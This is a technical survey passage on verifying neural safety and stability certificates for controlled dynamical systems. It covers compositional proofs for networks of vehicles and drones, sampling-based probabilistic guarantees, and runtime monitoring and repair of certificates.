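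Splitting the route into short legs makes the grid check easier. The agent moves about 0.1 per step, so it needs about 10 steps to reach the next room and about 40 for the whole route. Fewer steps allow a larger expected decrease ε per step, up to about 1/10 for a single room but only 1/40 for the route. With the same Lipschitz constants, the mesh for a single room can be up to four times as wide, so covering the same area takes up to 16 times fewer cells. However, each certificate is still a function of the whole state, so with six state variables and the earlier mesh of 0.01, every edge would need its own grid of 7.3 × 10^14 cells.

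### A tighter bound from the same certificate

Because multiplication lowers the guarantee so quickly, Žikelić and colleagues looked for a better bound on each edge. Let λ be the value that the RASM V must have at unsafe states. Ville's inequality limits the chance of failure to 1/λ. Their improvement uses two further facts:

- V falls in expectation by a fixed factor γ = 1 − ε/λ or better at each step. The decrease condition applies only where V is at most λ, so a fall of ε is at least a fraction ε/λ of the current value.
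- V cannot reach λ quickly. If no step moves the state by more than Δ, V rises by at most L_V·Δ per step. It therefore needs at least N = (λ − 1)/(L_V·Δ) steps, rounded down, to climb from 1 to λ.

Dividing V by γ^t at step t cancels the expected shrinkage, and the result is still a supermartingale. If V reaches λ at step N or later, this rescaled process reaches at least λ/γ^N. Ville's inequality limits the probability of this to γ^N/λ, which is smaller than the old bound by a factor of γ^N.

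For λ = 100, γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, Žikelić and colleagues calculate that the guarantee rises from 99% to 99.87%. These numbers are too favourable, because L_V must be at least (λ − 1)/D, where D is the distance between the initial and the unsafe states. N is therefore at most D/Δ. No two points in the nine rooms are more than 6 apart in the 1-norm, so a certificate with λ = 100 must have an L_V of at least 16.5. If the nearest wall is 0.5 from the starting square, N is at most 5 and γ^N is about 0.95. The new bound requires no extra checks, but it probably helps little when the agent starts near an unsafe state.

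### When local proofs add up

Suppose a system consists of ten subsystems with three state variables each. At the mesh used earlier, a separate grid for each subsystem gives about 34 million cells in total, and checking them takes about half a minute at a million checks per second. A single grid over all 30 variables has about 2 × 10^95 cells.

Ten separate proofs are enough only if the subsystems don't disturb one another too much. Take two subsystems with one variable each:

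x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + c·x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) + c·x₁(t).

Each subsystem alone halves its value at every step. When the two are coupled, each also adds c times the other's previous value. If both start at 1 and c is 0.4, both move to 0.9 and keep shrinking. If c is 0.6, both move to 1.1 and grow without limit, although neither subsystem itself has changed.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use a condition that rules out such growth. Each subsystem i has a function V_i that is 0 at the desired state and grows with distance from it. Leaving out external disturbances, the next value of V_i must be at most

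γ_ii·V_i + the sum of γ_ij·V_j over the neighbours j,

where the gains γ describe how strongly each subsystem's present state affects the next state of subsystem i. For every subsystem, the gains must add up to at most 1 − ε. The next value of every V_i is then at most 1 − ε times the largest present value in the network, so the largest value shrinks at every step. Control engineers call this a small-gain condition. In the example, V_i can be the absolute value of x_i, the gains are 0.5 and c, and the condition holds for every c below 0.5.

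The count of 34 million cells is too low for coupled subsystems, because the verifier has to check each local condition for all states of the neighbours too. With one neighbour, a three-variable subsystem needs a check over six variables. If a single number can summarise the neighbour, the check needs only four variables and about 1.6 billion cells. The exponent in the cell count depends on the size of a neighbourhood instead of the size of the network, so a network of a thousand subsystems needs a thousand such checks, or fewer if many subsystems are identical.

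### Networks of trucks and drones

*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) proved a related theorem in continuous time. A subsystem's certificate value has to fall only when it is at least a certain fraction of the largest value among its neighbours. The subsystem with the highest value always meets this condition, so the highest value keeps falling and the whole network settles.

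They also proved that certificates can carry over to larger networks. In a convoy, each truck measures its distance to the trucks in front and behind. Every truck in the middle of a long convoy therefore has the same surroundings as one in the middle of a five-truck convoy, and can use the same controller and certificate. The first and last trucks keep their own controllers and certificates.

Both theorems assume valid certificates, but Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on random samples without verifying them, so they call the learned functions candidates. They trained on five trucks and four drones. Their results for 100 trucks and 100 drones come from simulation, where tracking errors were up to 75% lower than with reinforcement learning. They estimate that training a central controller for 100 drones would take about 250 hours. They aimed for stability, which does not by itself rule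 out collisions.

In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) study collision avoidance using a graph control barrier function. The function takes the states of an agent and its nearest neighbours as input, and every agent uses the same function. Its value could jump as neighbours come and go, so they require a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range. They prove that if a function meets this requirement and the usual barrier conditions, any number of agents stay safe, provided they start in the region it certifies and choose actions that satisfy the conditions.

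The learned function is again only a candidate. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 8 agents, then tested it in simulations with more than 1,000 and on a swarm of small drones. In crowded two-dimensional environments with obstacles, the success rate was over 95%, compared with about 20% for their previous method. With complex nonlinear dynamics, it was over 55%, up from less than 10%. Some failures may be agents that did not reach their goals, which the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem's guarantee for any number of agents still doesn't apply to the trained network until someone verifies that network.

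### Verified certificates for networks

Zhou and colleagues did verify theirs, using Marabou, a solver for neural networks. In their 2025 work the property was string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. They compared training and verifying the whole network with doing so for a small network and reusing the result:

| System | Subsystems | Whole network | With reuse |
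|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle platoon | 10 | 1,773 seconds | 1,108 seconds |
| Vehicle platoon | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,108 seconds |
| Drone formation | 6 | over 4 hours | 1,200 seconds |
| Drone formation | 20 | over 4 hours | 1,210 seconds |
| Microgrid | 10 | over 4 hours | 920 seconds |
| Microgrid | 50 | over 4 hours | 1,051 seconds |

In a simulated platoon with a large, slow disturbance, the original controller let speed errors grow by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. The verified controller kept the factor at 0.993.

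*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) added safety. Each agent has a barrier function h_i that is positive in safe states. Its rate of change must be at least a weighted sum of its own value and its neighbours' values, with nonnegative weights for the neighbours. If h_i falls to zero while all the others are at zero or above, this sum is not negative, so h_i cannot fall below zero. Training and verification took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 for six, and timed out for 30. With reuse, they report the same 2,223 seconds for 300 vehicles, because they check nothing new.

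The proof of that last step has a gap. Both works state the reuse theorem for a one-to-one map from the subsystems of the new network to those of the verified one, and no such map exists from 300 vehicles to three. The 2023 theorem on convoys avoids this problem by matching each truck's neighbourhood separately, so a similar argument could probably justify the reuse where the neighbourhoods match. Until that argument is made, the proofs for three and six vehicles are more reliable than the figure for 300.

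The verifier also checks neural models of the vehicles, with a margin for the models' errors. Zhou and colleagues set this margin by measuring the error on a grid over the states of a subsystem and its neighbours, so part of the exponential growth in computation remains even though Marabou itself uses no grid. The margin in the 2025 theorem also covers errors between the grid points, while the 2026 theorem includes only the largest error at the points.

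### What splitting costs

Small-gain conditions count every influence as harmful, including influences that cancel. Change one sign in the earlier example:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + 0.6·x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t) − 0.6·x₁(t).

This system spirals inward, and its distance from zero shrinks by 22% at every step. Yet no choice of V₁ and V₂ satisfies the condition. When both variables equal some number a, x₁ moves to 1.1a. When they have size a but opposite signs, x₂ moves to 1.1a in size. To satisfy the condition in both cases, the values of V₁ and V₂ would have to decrease as the variables grow. A single certificate for the whole system, x₁² + x₂², proves stability.

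Recent work tries to relax the conditions. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (2026) imposes a small-gain condition only near the boundary of the safe region, where the coupling can determine whether the system stays safe. Other methods use finite data instead of models of the subsystems. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a barrier certificate for each unknown subsystem and combines them under a small-gain condition. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) covers only monotone subsystems, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one.

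Some systems, such as the inverted pendulum, can't be divided at all. In a simple simulation of the pendulum, the next angle is the current angle plus the angular velocity times the time step. When the velocity is zero, the angle doesn't change, so the angle's gain on itself is at least 1. The gains therefore can't add up to less than 1, and the two variables need a joint certificate. Convoys and drone swarms suit this method because they consist of many similar parts with weak links between them, whereas the variables of a single machine often depend on one another as closely as the pendulum's do.

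## Checking certificates by random sampling

The proofs in the previous sections cover every state. A tester who accepts a small, stated chance of error can check randomly chosen states or runs instead, and the number of samples then doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Researchers use random samples in three ways:

- They test a finished certificate by checking its conditions at random states.
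- They build a certificate from random data and bound how often it fails on new data. This is called the scenario approach.
- They simulate whole runs of the controller and count the failures, without using a certificate.

A bound on the share of bad states is a very different guarantee from a bound on the share of bad runs, although the two look alike.

### How many samples a test needs

Suppose a certificate violates its conditions on a share ε or more of the state space. A random state misses the violating set with probability at most 1 − ε, so N independent states all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). This is at most δ if

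N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

If ln(1/δ)/ε random samples show no violation, the tester can state with confidence 1 − δ that the share of states violating the certificate is below ε. For δ of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8, so an ε of 0.01 needs about 1,400 samples and an ε of one in a million needs about 14 million. At a million checks per second, the larger test takes 14 seconds, regardless of the number of state variables. The grid check with six variables and a mesh of 0.01 would take 23 years at the same speed.

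The confidence measures how reliably the test rejects bad certificates. Of a million certificates that each violate the conditions on a share ε or more of the states, on average at most about one would pass. The chance that a passing certificate is bad also depends on how many bad ones the learner produces.

The derivation assumes that the certificate was fixed before the tester drew the samples. A learner that trains on the violations from one test therefore needs fresh samples for the next. If training and testing may repeat for 20 rounds, each round can use δ/20 in place of δ, which raises the logarithm from 13.8 to 16.8 and the number of samples by about a fifth.

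A larger test gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to pass. A certificate with a true violating share of 0.1% satisfies a limit of 1%, yet it has only a 25% chance of passing 1,400 samples without a violation. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) describes this trade-off for a test in which a single violation invalidates the certificate. A tester can also allow a few violations and calculate the bound from the binomial distribution, but this requires more samples for the same ε.

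Noise adds computation to each check, because the expected decrease condition averages over disturbances. In the pendulum task, noise shifts the angle by up to 0.01 radians either way. If the certificate's Lipschitz constant is 330, its next value can vary over a range of 6.6. Estimating the expected value at a single state to within 0.05, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, then takes about 120,000 random disturbances under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average. The tester can avoid this second layer of sampling by dividing the noise into cells, as the grid verifiers do.

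### How the exponent returns

The number of samples depends only on ε and δ, but the ε that an engineer needs may depend on the dimension. Suppose a certificate fails inside a cube with side 0.1 in a state space where every variable runs from 0 to 1. With d variables, the cube fills 10^(−d) of the space. With δ at one in a million, ruling out such a cube takes:

| State variables | Share of the space | Samples | Time at a million per second |
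|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^−2 | 1,400 | about a millisecond |
| 4 | 10^−4 | 140,000 | 0.14 seconds |
| 6 | 10^−6 | 14 million | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 10^−8 | 1.4 billion | 23 minutes |
| 12 | 10^−12 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 160 days |

A regular grid with a spacing of 0.1 needs about 10^d points to put one in every cube of side 0.1, and random sampling needs about 14 times as many. Sampling takes little computation only when a violation on a small share of the states is acceptable.

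The set of states that violate a certificate can be tiny even if every run passes through it. Suppose a system has six state variables, and its controller halves each variable's distance from the target at every step. After four steps, every run that started in the unit cube is inside a cube with side 1/16, which fills about 6 × 10^(−8) of the unit cube's volume. If the certificate fails throughout this smaller cube, a test of 14 million states drawn uniformly from the unit cube would still have about a 43% chance of missing the violation.

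Converting a share of states into a share of runs requires knowing how strongly the runs concentrate. If a run at some step is at most c times as likely to be in any region as a uniformly drawn state is, its chance of being in the violating set at that step is at most c·ε. In the example, c doubles for each variable at each step, so with six variables it reaches 2^24, or about 17 million, after four steps. An ε of one in a million then gives no bound, because c·ε exceeds 1. A good controller weakens the bound further by bringing many different states together near the target.

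### Conformal prediction

Several recent papers test learned certificates by conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to predictions. In its split form, the tester assigns each state a score that is positive if any of the certificate's conditions fails there, and calculates the score at N random states not used in training. A new state drawn the same way is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so its score exceeds the highest of the N scores with probability at most 1/(N + 1). If that highest score is zero or less, the conditions hold at the new state with probability at least N/(N + 1).

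With 999 samples and no violation, the chance of a violation at a new state is thus at most 0.1%. For the same data, the earlier formula gives a weaker bound of 1.4%, at a confidence of 99.9999%. The conformal figure is lower because it averages over all the samples the tester might have drawn, including misleading ones, whereas the earlier formula limits how often the sample is misleading. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that some variants of conformal prediction give guarantees closer to the earlier formula's. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) also relates the two methods mathematically by showing that split conformal prediction can be reduced to a scenario problem.

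*Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) applies a conformal test to learned Lyapunov and barrier functions, sampling states from the robot's whole workspace. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) use one for control barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations, and try it on models of a point mass and a unicycle. They chose it because they find the bounds from solvers and bound propagation too loose. They say they aim to verify safety across the entire state space, but a conformal test cannot do that because it limits only the probability of a violation at a random state.

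Conformal prediction can also correct a certificate. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), a state counts as safe if its learned value exceeds a threshold. The method raises the threshold until the probability that a state above it is unsafe falls below a chosen limit. This shrinks the safe region, but it only shifts the learned function by a constant, so the gradients stay the same and a controller that uses them needs no retraining.

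In the terminology of *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022), sampling can validate a certificate's conditions but does not certify them.

### Building a certificate from samples

In the scenario approach, an optimiser searches for a certificate that satisfies the conditions on all the sampled data. The simple formula no longer applies, because the optimiser has seen the samples and may have fitted the certificate to them. Samari and colleagues give a sample size that accounts for this. For a convex problem with m adjustable numbers, it is enough to draw

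N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. The solution then violates the conditions on new data with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

The formula includes m because at most m samples determine the solution of a convex problem. The others could be removed without changing the solution, so they serve almost as a fresh test of it. Polynomial certificates fit this scheme because their conditions are linear in the coefficients. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two state variables, 210 with six and 1,820 with twelve. With one extra variable for the optimiser, an ε of 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, the formula requires about 6,000, 45,000 and 367,000 samples respectively. That growth is polynomial in the dimension, but an ε of 0.01 still allows the small violating sets described above. Samari and colleagues also note that the method cannot exclude rare but critical violations.

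With a Lipschitz constant, the guarantee can cover every state instead of allowing a share of them to violate the certificate's conditions. The argument is the same as for the grid check, except that it uses measured next states instead of a model. Random samples may leave a gap, so the guarantee still carries a confidence level. It is certain only if the samples lie on a grid and the system has no noise. In both cases, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

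Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use the scenario approach for systems whose equations and noise are both unknown. They start the system at random states and record where it goes next, several times from each state. They then fit a polynomial stochastic barrier function that is at least λ at unsafe states and whose expected value may rise by up to c per step. To allow for sampling error, they add a margin to the measured averages. Over H steps, the probability of staying safe is then at least

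1 − (1 + c·H)/λ.

With λ = 100 and c = 0.01, the bound is 98% for 100 steps and 89% for 1,000. Allowing a small rise makes a certificate easier to find, but the guarantee then depends on the number of steps.

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, question several proofs of this type because they take a bound on the error of a sample average that holds for one fixed certificate and apply it to a certificate chosen after seeing the data. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates independently has a 0.1% chance of looking valid when it is not. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and an optimiser searching for a valid certificate will tend to select it. Wu and colleagues say the step needs further justification, but they do not show that the published results are wrong.

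### Neural certificates learned from runs

A neural certificate has too many weights for the scenario formula to be useful, and training it is not a convex problem. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) therefore count how many of the samples the training needed. Each sample is a whole run from a random initial state.

During training, the algorithm keeps a list of runs and usually follows the gradient for the worst run on the list. When another run has an equal or higher loss and a conflicting gradient, the algorithm follows that run's gradient instead and adds the run to the list. Training on the listed runs alone would produce the same network, so the other runs can be used to test it. A shorter list gives a better bound. If the certificate still violates its conditions on some runs, the algorithm discards the listed runs and trains again, but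 the discarded runs still count towards the list's length.

For safety over T steps, the certificate is a barrier certificate whose value may rise at each step, but by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on the initial set and its lowest value on the unsafe set. A run that starts in the initial set therefore cannot reach the unsafe set within T steps. Rickard and colleagues check the conditions on the initial and unsafe sets only at a dense set of points, so a complete proof would also need a verifier for those conditions. Verifying them would be easier than verifying a decrease condition because they don't involve the system's dynamics.

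In their experiments they used 1,000 runs and a confidence of 99.999%, and averaged the results over five repetitions. For comparison, they also calculated a bound directly from the number of runs that failed, without a certificate:

| Task | State variables | Bound with certificate | Time | Bound from runs alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 2 | 2.6% | 4.4 hours | 1.1% | 2.5 seconds |
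| Stay safe | 2 | 4.4% | 2.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |
| Reach and avoid | 2 | 3.5% | 4.1 hours | 1.1% | 6.0 seconds |
| Stay safe | 8 | 1.9% | 0.3 seconds | 1.1% | 2.3 seconds |
| Stay safe, with some unsafe runs | 2 | 38.7% | 9.0 hours | 3.8% | 4.4 seconds |

Each bound limits the probability that a new run fails or, for the certificate, that the certificate's conditions fail on that run. The 1.1% comes from applying the first formula to 1,000 runs without a failure. The eight-variable system took the least time because its initial and unsafe sets were easy to separate, so dimension was not the main source of difficulty here. In the last task, about 1.3% of the runs failed, but the certificate's bound was about 30 times as high because the algorithm had to discard many runs before it found a certificate that fitted the rest.

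Testing runs directly was better in all five tasks for anyone who wants only a failure rate. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is useful in its own right and could later help design controllers. They also find that the two bounds differ only marginally with enough runs, at least when no run fails.

They then compared their method with an earlier one that combines random samples with Lipschitz constants. On a motor with two state variables, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to conclude, with 99% confidence, that every run is safe. With 1,000 runs and about a second of computation, their method showed with the same confidence that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. On a system with four variables, 10^19 samples would have given the earlier method a confidence of only 10^(−30), while the new method gave a bound of about 2%, again from 1,000 runs. Guaranteeing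 that every run is safe was therefore impractical on the four-variable system, but the bound on the share of unsafe runs was almost as low as for the motor.

### Testing whole runs

Engineers have long tested controllers by simulating random runs, known as Monte Carlo testing. If 1,400 runs from random initial states all succeed, the failure rate is below 1% with 99.9999% confidence. Showing a success rate above 99.9999% with the same confidence takes 14 million runs, or 23 minutes at 100 steps per run and a million steps per second. For the pendulum, Badings and colleagues proved the same probability in a little over two minutes, so simulation has no advantage there. With twelve state variables, where no grid verifier could finish, the test needs the same number of runs, and only the time per simulated step increases.

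A reach-avoid supermartingale guarantees the success probability from every initial state, while a Monte Carlo test gives an average over the initial states. Suppose a controller always fails from a cube of initial states whose side is one tenth as long as that of the initial region. With six variables, the cube contains one initial state in a million, so the controller could meet a 99.9999% requirement on average and still fail every time it starts there. The number of samples needed to check for such failures therefore grows exponentially with the number of variables, unless the tester already knows where the system will start and how often.

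### Errors that accumulate over time

Some methods compute, at each state, an action that is only probably safe. Žikelić and colleagues consider these methods unsuitable for long or infinite horizons because the errors add up over the steps. The same objection applies to a certificate with a small chance of failure at each step. If that chance is at most 0.01% from every state, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is about 90%. A controller that acts ten times per second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, and the guaranteed probability for the hour is below 3%.

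Testing whole runs avoids this for a fixed horizon. Each one-hour run counts as a single sample, so 1,400 successful runs bound the failure rate for the whole hour at 1%, though they prove nothing about the second hour. This takes as much simulation as testing individual steps. To guarantee the same 1% from individual steps, the chance of failure per step would have to be below 1 in 3.6 million, and showing this takes about 50 million samples, which is also the number of steps in 1,400 one-hour runs. But a test on whole runs samples the states that the controller actually visits, and it doesn't count a bad step from which the system recovers.

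Wu and colleagues face the same accumulation in their finite-time work. They assume that the system's equations are known but the noise distribution is not, so they sample disturbances instead of states. For each sampled disturbance, sum-of-squares programming proves the barrier condition at every state. The system leaves the resulting region in one step with probability at most ε, so it stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

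The second claim needs a guarantee that holds for all states in the region at once. Wu and colleagues derive a more general bound, which holds with confidence 1 − δ for any one state chosen in advance. It doesn't extend to several steps, because a run moves to states that nobody chose beforehand. It also takes more data. For a certificate with 15 coefficients, an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.001, it needs about 66,000 disturbances, compared with about 4,400 for the scenario formula.

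Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, stop the accumulation. Their method relies on a robust invariant set, which is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. It has two parts:

1. Find such a set by sum-of-squares programming. This needs the range of the disturbances but not their probabilities, so it involves no statistical error.
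2. Use sampled disturbances to find states from which the system probably reaches that set safely within K steps.

Once the system is in the set, it stays there forever. The probability of permanent safety is therefore at least (1 − ε)^K, where K is the number of steps needed to reach the set. With ε = 0.03, this is 97% for one step, 86% for five and 63% for fifteen. From one starting state in a two-variable example, the system reaches the set within two steps, so the probability of permanent safety is at least 94%. The finite-time bound for the same state falls below 5% after 100 steps.

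In that example, the invariant set fills 10% of the safe region. The method guarantees permanent safety with probability at least 80% on 43% of the region, and with probability at least 50% on 74%. For the largest of the nine benchmarks, which has six state variables, the invariant set fills 6.5% of the region, and the 80% and 50% guarantees cover 19% and 73% of it. That computation took about nine minutes. All these guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

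The method requires polynomial equations, so it doesn't directly apply to a neural controller. The disturbances must also lie within a known, bounded range and be able to come arbitrarily close to any value in it. Under these conditions, Wu, Ong and Xue prove that if the safe region contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state. No method could then certify permanent safety. A reach-avoid guarantee can still exist for such a system, because the system only has to stay safe until it reaches the target.

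## Monitoring the certificate while the system runs

Engineers can keep checking a certificate after the system goes into service. A runtime monitor evaluates the certificate at each new state and issues a warning if a condition fails. Because it evaluates one state at a time, it needs no grid and can run on systems with far more state variables than a static verifier can handle. However, it checks only the states that the system visits.

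### Warning before the system is unsafe

The simplest monitor checks for unsafe states. On a delivery drone, it would report a collision only after impact. It can't monitor stability, because stability depends on where a run settles in the limit, and no finite part of a run can violate it.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, monitor the certificate as well as the property. Their systems run in continuous time without noise, but the equations are unknown, so the monitor relies on states sampled about every tenth of a second. The barrier function B must meet the usual conditions at initial and unsafe states, and where B ≤ 0, its rate of increase must be at most −B. This limit shrinks to zero as B approaches zero, so B never crosses zero.

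Suppose B goes from −0.5 to −0.42 in 0.1 seconds. It is rising at 0.8 per second, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 per second at B = −0.5, so the monitor warns. At that rate, B would take about another half second to reach zero, and the drone may still be far from any obstacle.

The difference between two observations only approximates the rate of change. Shortening the interval between observations reduces the error, but the monitor can still miss a small violation. For stability, the same monitor, CertPM, checks that a Lyapunov function decreases from one observation to the next.

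A second monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach an unsafe state or violate the certificate. It searches for the accelerations, within a physical limit, that would cause either outcome soonest, and compares the resulting times with thresholds the user sets. In the drone and ship runs that Yu and colleagues plot, PredPM predicted that B would exceed zero before it predicted an unsafe state. The search uses gradient descent, which may not find the fastest route, so the true time can be shorter than the estimate.

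### Retraining on the flagged states

Yu and colleagues mainly use the warnings to repair the networks. They simulate many runs, collect the flagged states, and retrain the controller and certificate on those states with the usual penalties for violated conditions. They can also freeze the controller and retrain only the certificate.

Their main test was a drone with eight state variables flying among 1,024 other drones. The initial controller and certificate came from SABLAS, an existing method for learning both together. They monitored 1,000 runs of two minutes each, retrained, and averaged the results over 50 further runs:

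| Training data from | Time outside the unsafe set | Time with B at most 0 | Time the rate condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 96.61% | not reported | not reported |
| CertPM | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| PredPM, three threshold settings | 98.67% to 99.09% | 100% | 90.11% to 91.67% |

On a two-minute flight, the drone would spend about 7 seconds in unsafe states without retraining, 4 seconds after retraining on unsafe states alone, and 1 second after retraining with CertPM. The extra data from certificate violations made a large difference. The results for CertPM and PredPM are too close to rank the two.

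The last column also shows that these warnings would be hard to use in flight, because most of them result from a poor certificate rather than danger to the drone. Before retraining, the rate condition failed more than half the time, although the drone was safe 94% of the time. Even after retraining, it failed for about 11 seconds of every two minutes.

The second benchmark was a ship with six state variables. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, but its certificate often failed. Yu and colleagues retrained only the certificate, first on data from 15,000 runs and then from another 20,000, and violations became much rarer. Repairing a Lyapunov function for the drone also took more data than repairing the barrier. After 25,000 monitored runs, the function decreased as required 91% of the time, up from 83%.

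Yu and colleagues note that retraining comes with no guarantees and could in principle make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. Even after the monitor stops finding violations, the certificate may fail in states that no run has visited.

A repair can come with a proof if a verifier checks the repaired part. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair a verified system that meets a new obstacle after deployment. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they first try to adapt the old certificate by linear programming. If that fails, they adjust the controller too, and as a last resort they retrain both. A verifier then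 checks the repaired part, and also checks that runs entering or leaving the box arrive at states where the certificate value is at most zero.

Repairing the controllers succeeded on four benchmarks with five new obstacles and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and took 17.3 times as long where it worked. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

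The local check still uses a grid. In a system with six state variables, a box one fifth as wide as the state space in every dimension has 1/15,625 of its volume. At the mesh of 0.01 used earlier, the box still contains about 47 billion cells, which would take 13 hours to check at a million per second. A new obstacle usually restricts only position, so the box may have to span the full range of velocities, which would add more cells.

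### Verifying only what the system can reach soon

CertPM checks states the system has already reached. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead verifies the certificate over every state the system could reach in the next few seconds.

One reason to check the certificate only along the system's trajectory is that this takes far fewer points than checking the whole state space. Suppose each of d state variables runs from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant is L, and the check needs precision c. A grid over the whole space needs about (L/c)^d points, while a grid along a single trajectory needs only about L/c. With L/c = 100 and six variables, the full grid needs about a trillion points and the trajectory needs about a hundred.

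The count is right for a known trajectory of length about 1, but the trajectory isn't known in advance, so the monitor has to cover every state the system might reach. That region generally has as many dimensions as the state space. If each variable could move by up to 0.05 in either direction within the lookahead horizon, the region would be a cube with side 0.1 and need about a million points. That is a million times fewer than the full grid, but checking them would still take a second at a million checks per second, and the monitor would have to repeat the check at every step. Doubling the width of the region would multiply the number of points by 64. A short lookahead reduces the base of the exponential, but the exponent is still d.

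The region can grow even faster with the horizon. For a spacecraft with unknown but limited thrust in three directions, the uncertainty in each velocity grows in proportion to the horizon h, and the uncertainty in each position in proportion to h². The volume of a box around the reachable states therefore grows as h⁹. Looking five times as far ahead makes the box about two million times as large, so a monitor that looks far ahead needs a better verification method than a grid.

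### When a passed check is a guarantee

Their monitor has two exchangeable parts. One computes a region that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. The other verifies the certificate's conditions on that region. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound under these assumptions:

- The region really does contain all the states the system can reach.
- The verifier is correct on every region.
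- If the monitor reads a state every ε seconds and must guarantee the next h seconds, each check covers 2ε + h seconds and finishes in less than ε.

If every check so far has passed, the certificate's conditions hold along the run from the start until h seconds from now. The proof also assumes that someone verified the first ε + h seconds of the run before it started.

The extra 2ε allows for the delay in computing the verdict. Suppose a vehicle needs 5 seconds to stop and the monitor reads its state every 0.1 seconds. A check takes up to 0.1 seconds, and its verdict must hold for another 0.1 seconds until the next one arrives, so the check must cover 5.2 seconds. If checks take longer than ε, the monitor can run several in parallel, with a longer horizon to cover the delay.

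The first assumption usually requires a model of the system, although the monitor needs to know only the limits on the controller's actions, not the controller itself. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) uses Taylor expansion to predict future states from past ones without a model. Such a prediction could supply the region, but the theorem would apply only if the prediction error had a guaranteed bound.

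### The satellite study

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another in orbit. The simulation has six state variables, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The certificates were ReLU networks.

The monitor first computes a cone of reachable states. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the satellite is safe for the whole horizon even if the certificate is invalid, so the monitor skips the certificate check. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero. It verifies the linear piece of the network at that point, then the neighbouring pieces of the boundary that meet the cone. Because this version can skip the certificate check, a pass shows that the satellite is safe for the horizon, but not always that the certificate is valid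 there.

For comparison, they ran SEEV, the static verifier that moves from piece to piece along the whole boundary:

| Certificate network | SEEV | Runs flagged with 40 steps of lookahead | With 120 steps | With 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | valid, 50 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | valid, 253 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
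| 16 layers of 16 units | invalid, 6 seconds | 5 | 68 | 181 |

Each row covers 323 runs from random initial states. For the 8-layer network, the published counts of flagged and unflagged runs don't always add up to 323. Its unflagged counts are identical to those for the 16-layer network, whose totals do come to 323, so one row may contain a copying error.

The monitor found violations in the 8-layer certificate, which SEEV had neither verified nor refuted in two hours. This fits the earlier finding that counterexamples take much less computation to find than proofs.

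The average time per step stayed below 16 milliseconds for all networks and horizons. For the smallest network, it rose only from 2.5 to 4.1 milliseconds as the lookahead increased from 40 to 200 steps, while the volume of reachable states may have grown a millionfold. The time doesn't grow with that volume because the monitor checks only pieces of the boundary, and only when the cone reaches an unsafe state. Much of its speed therefore comes from the ReLU verifier rather than the argument about trajectories.

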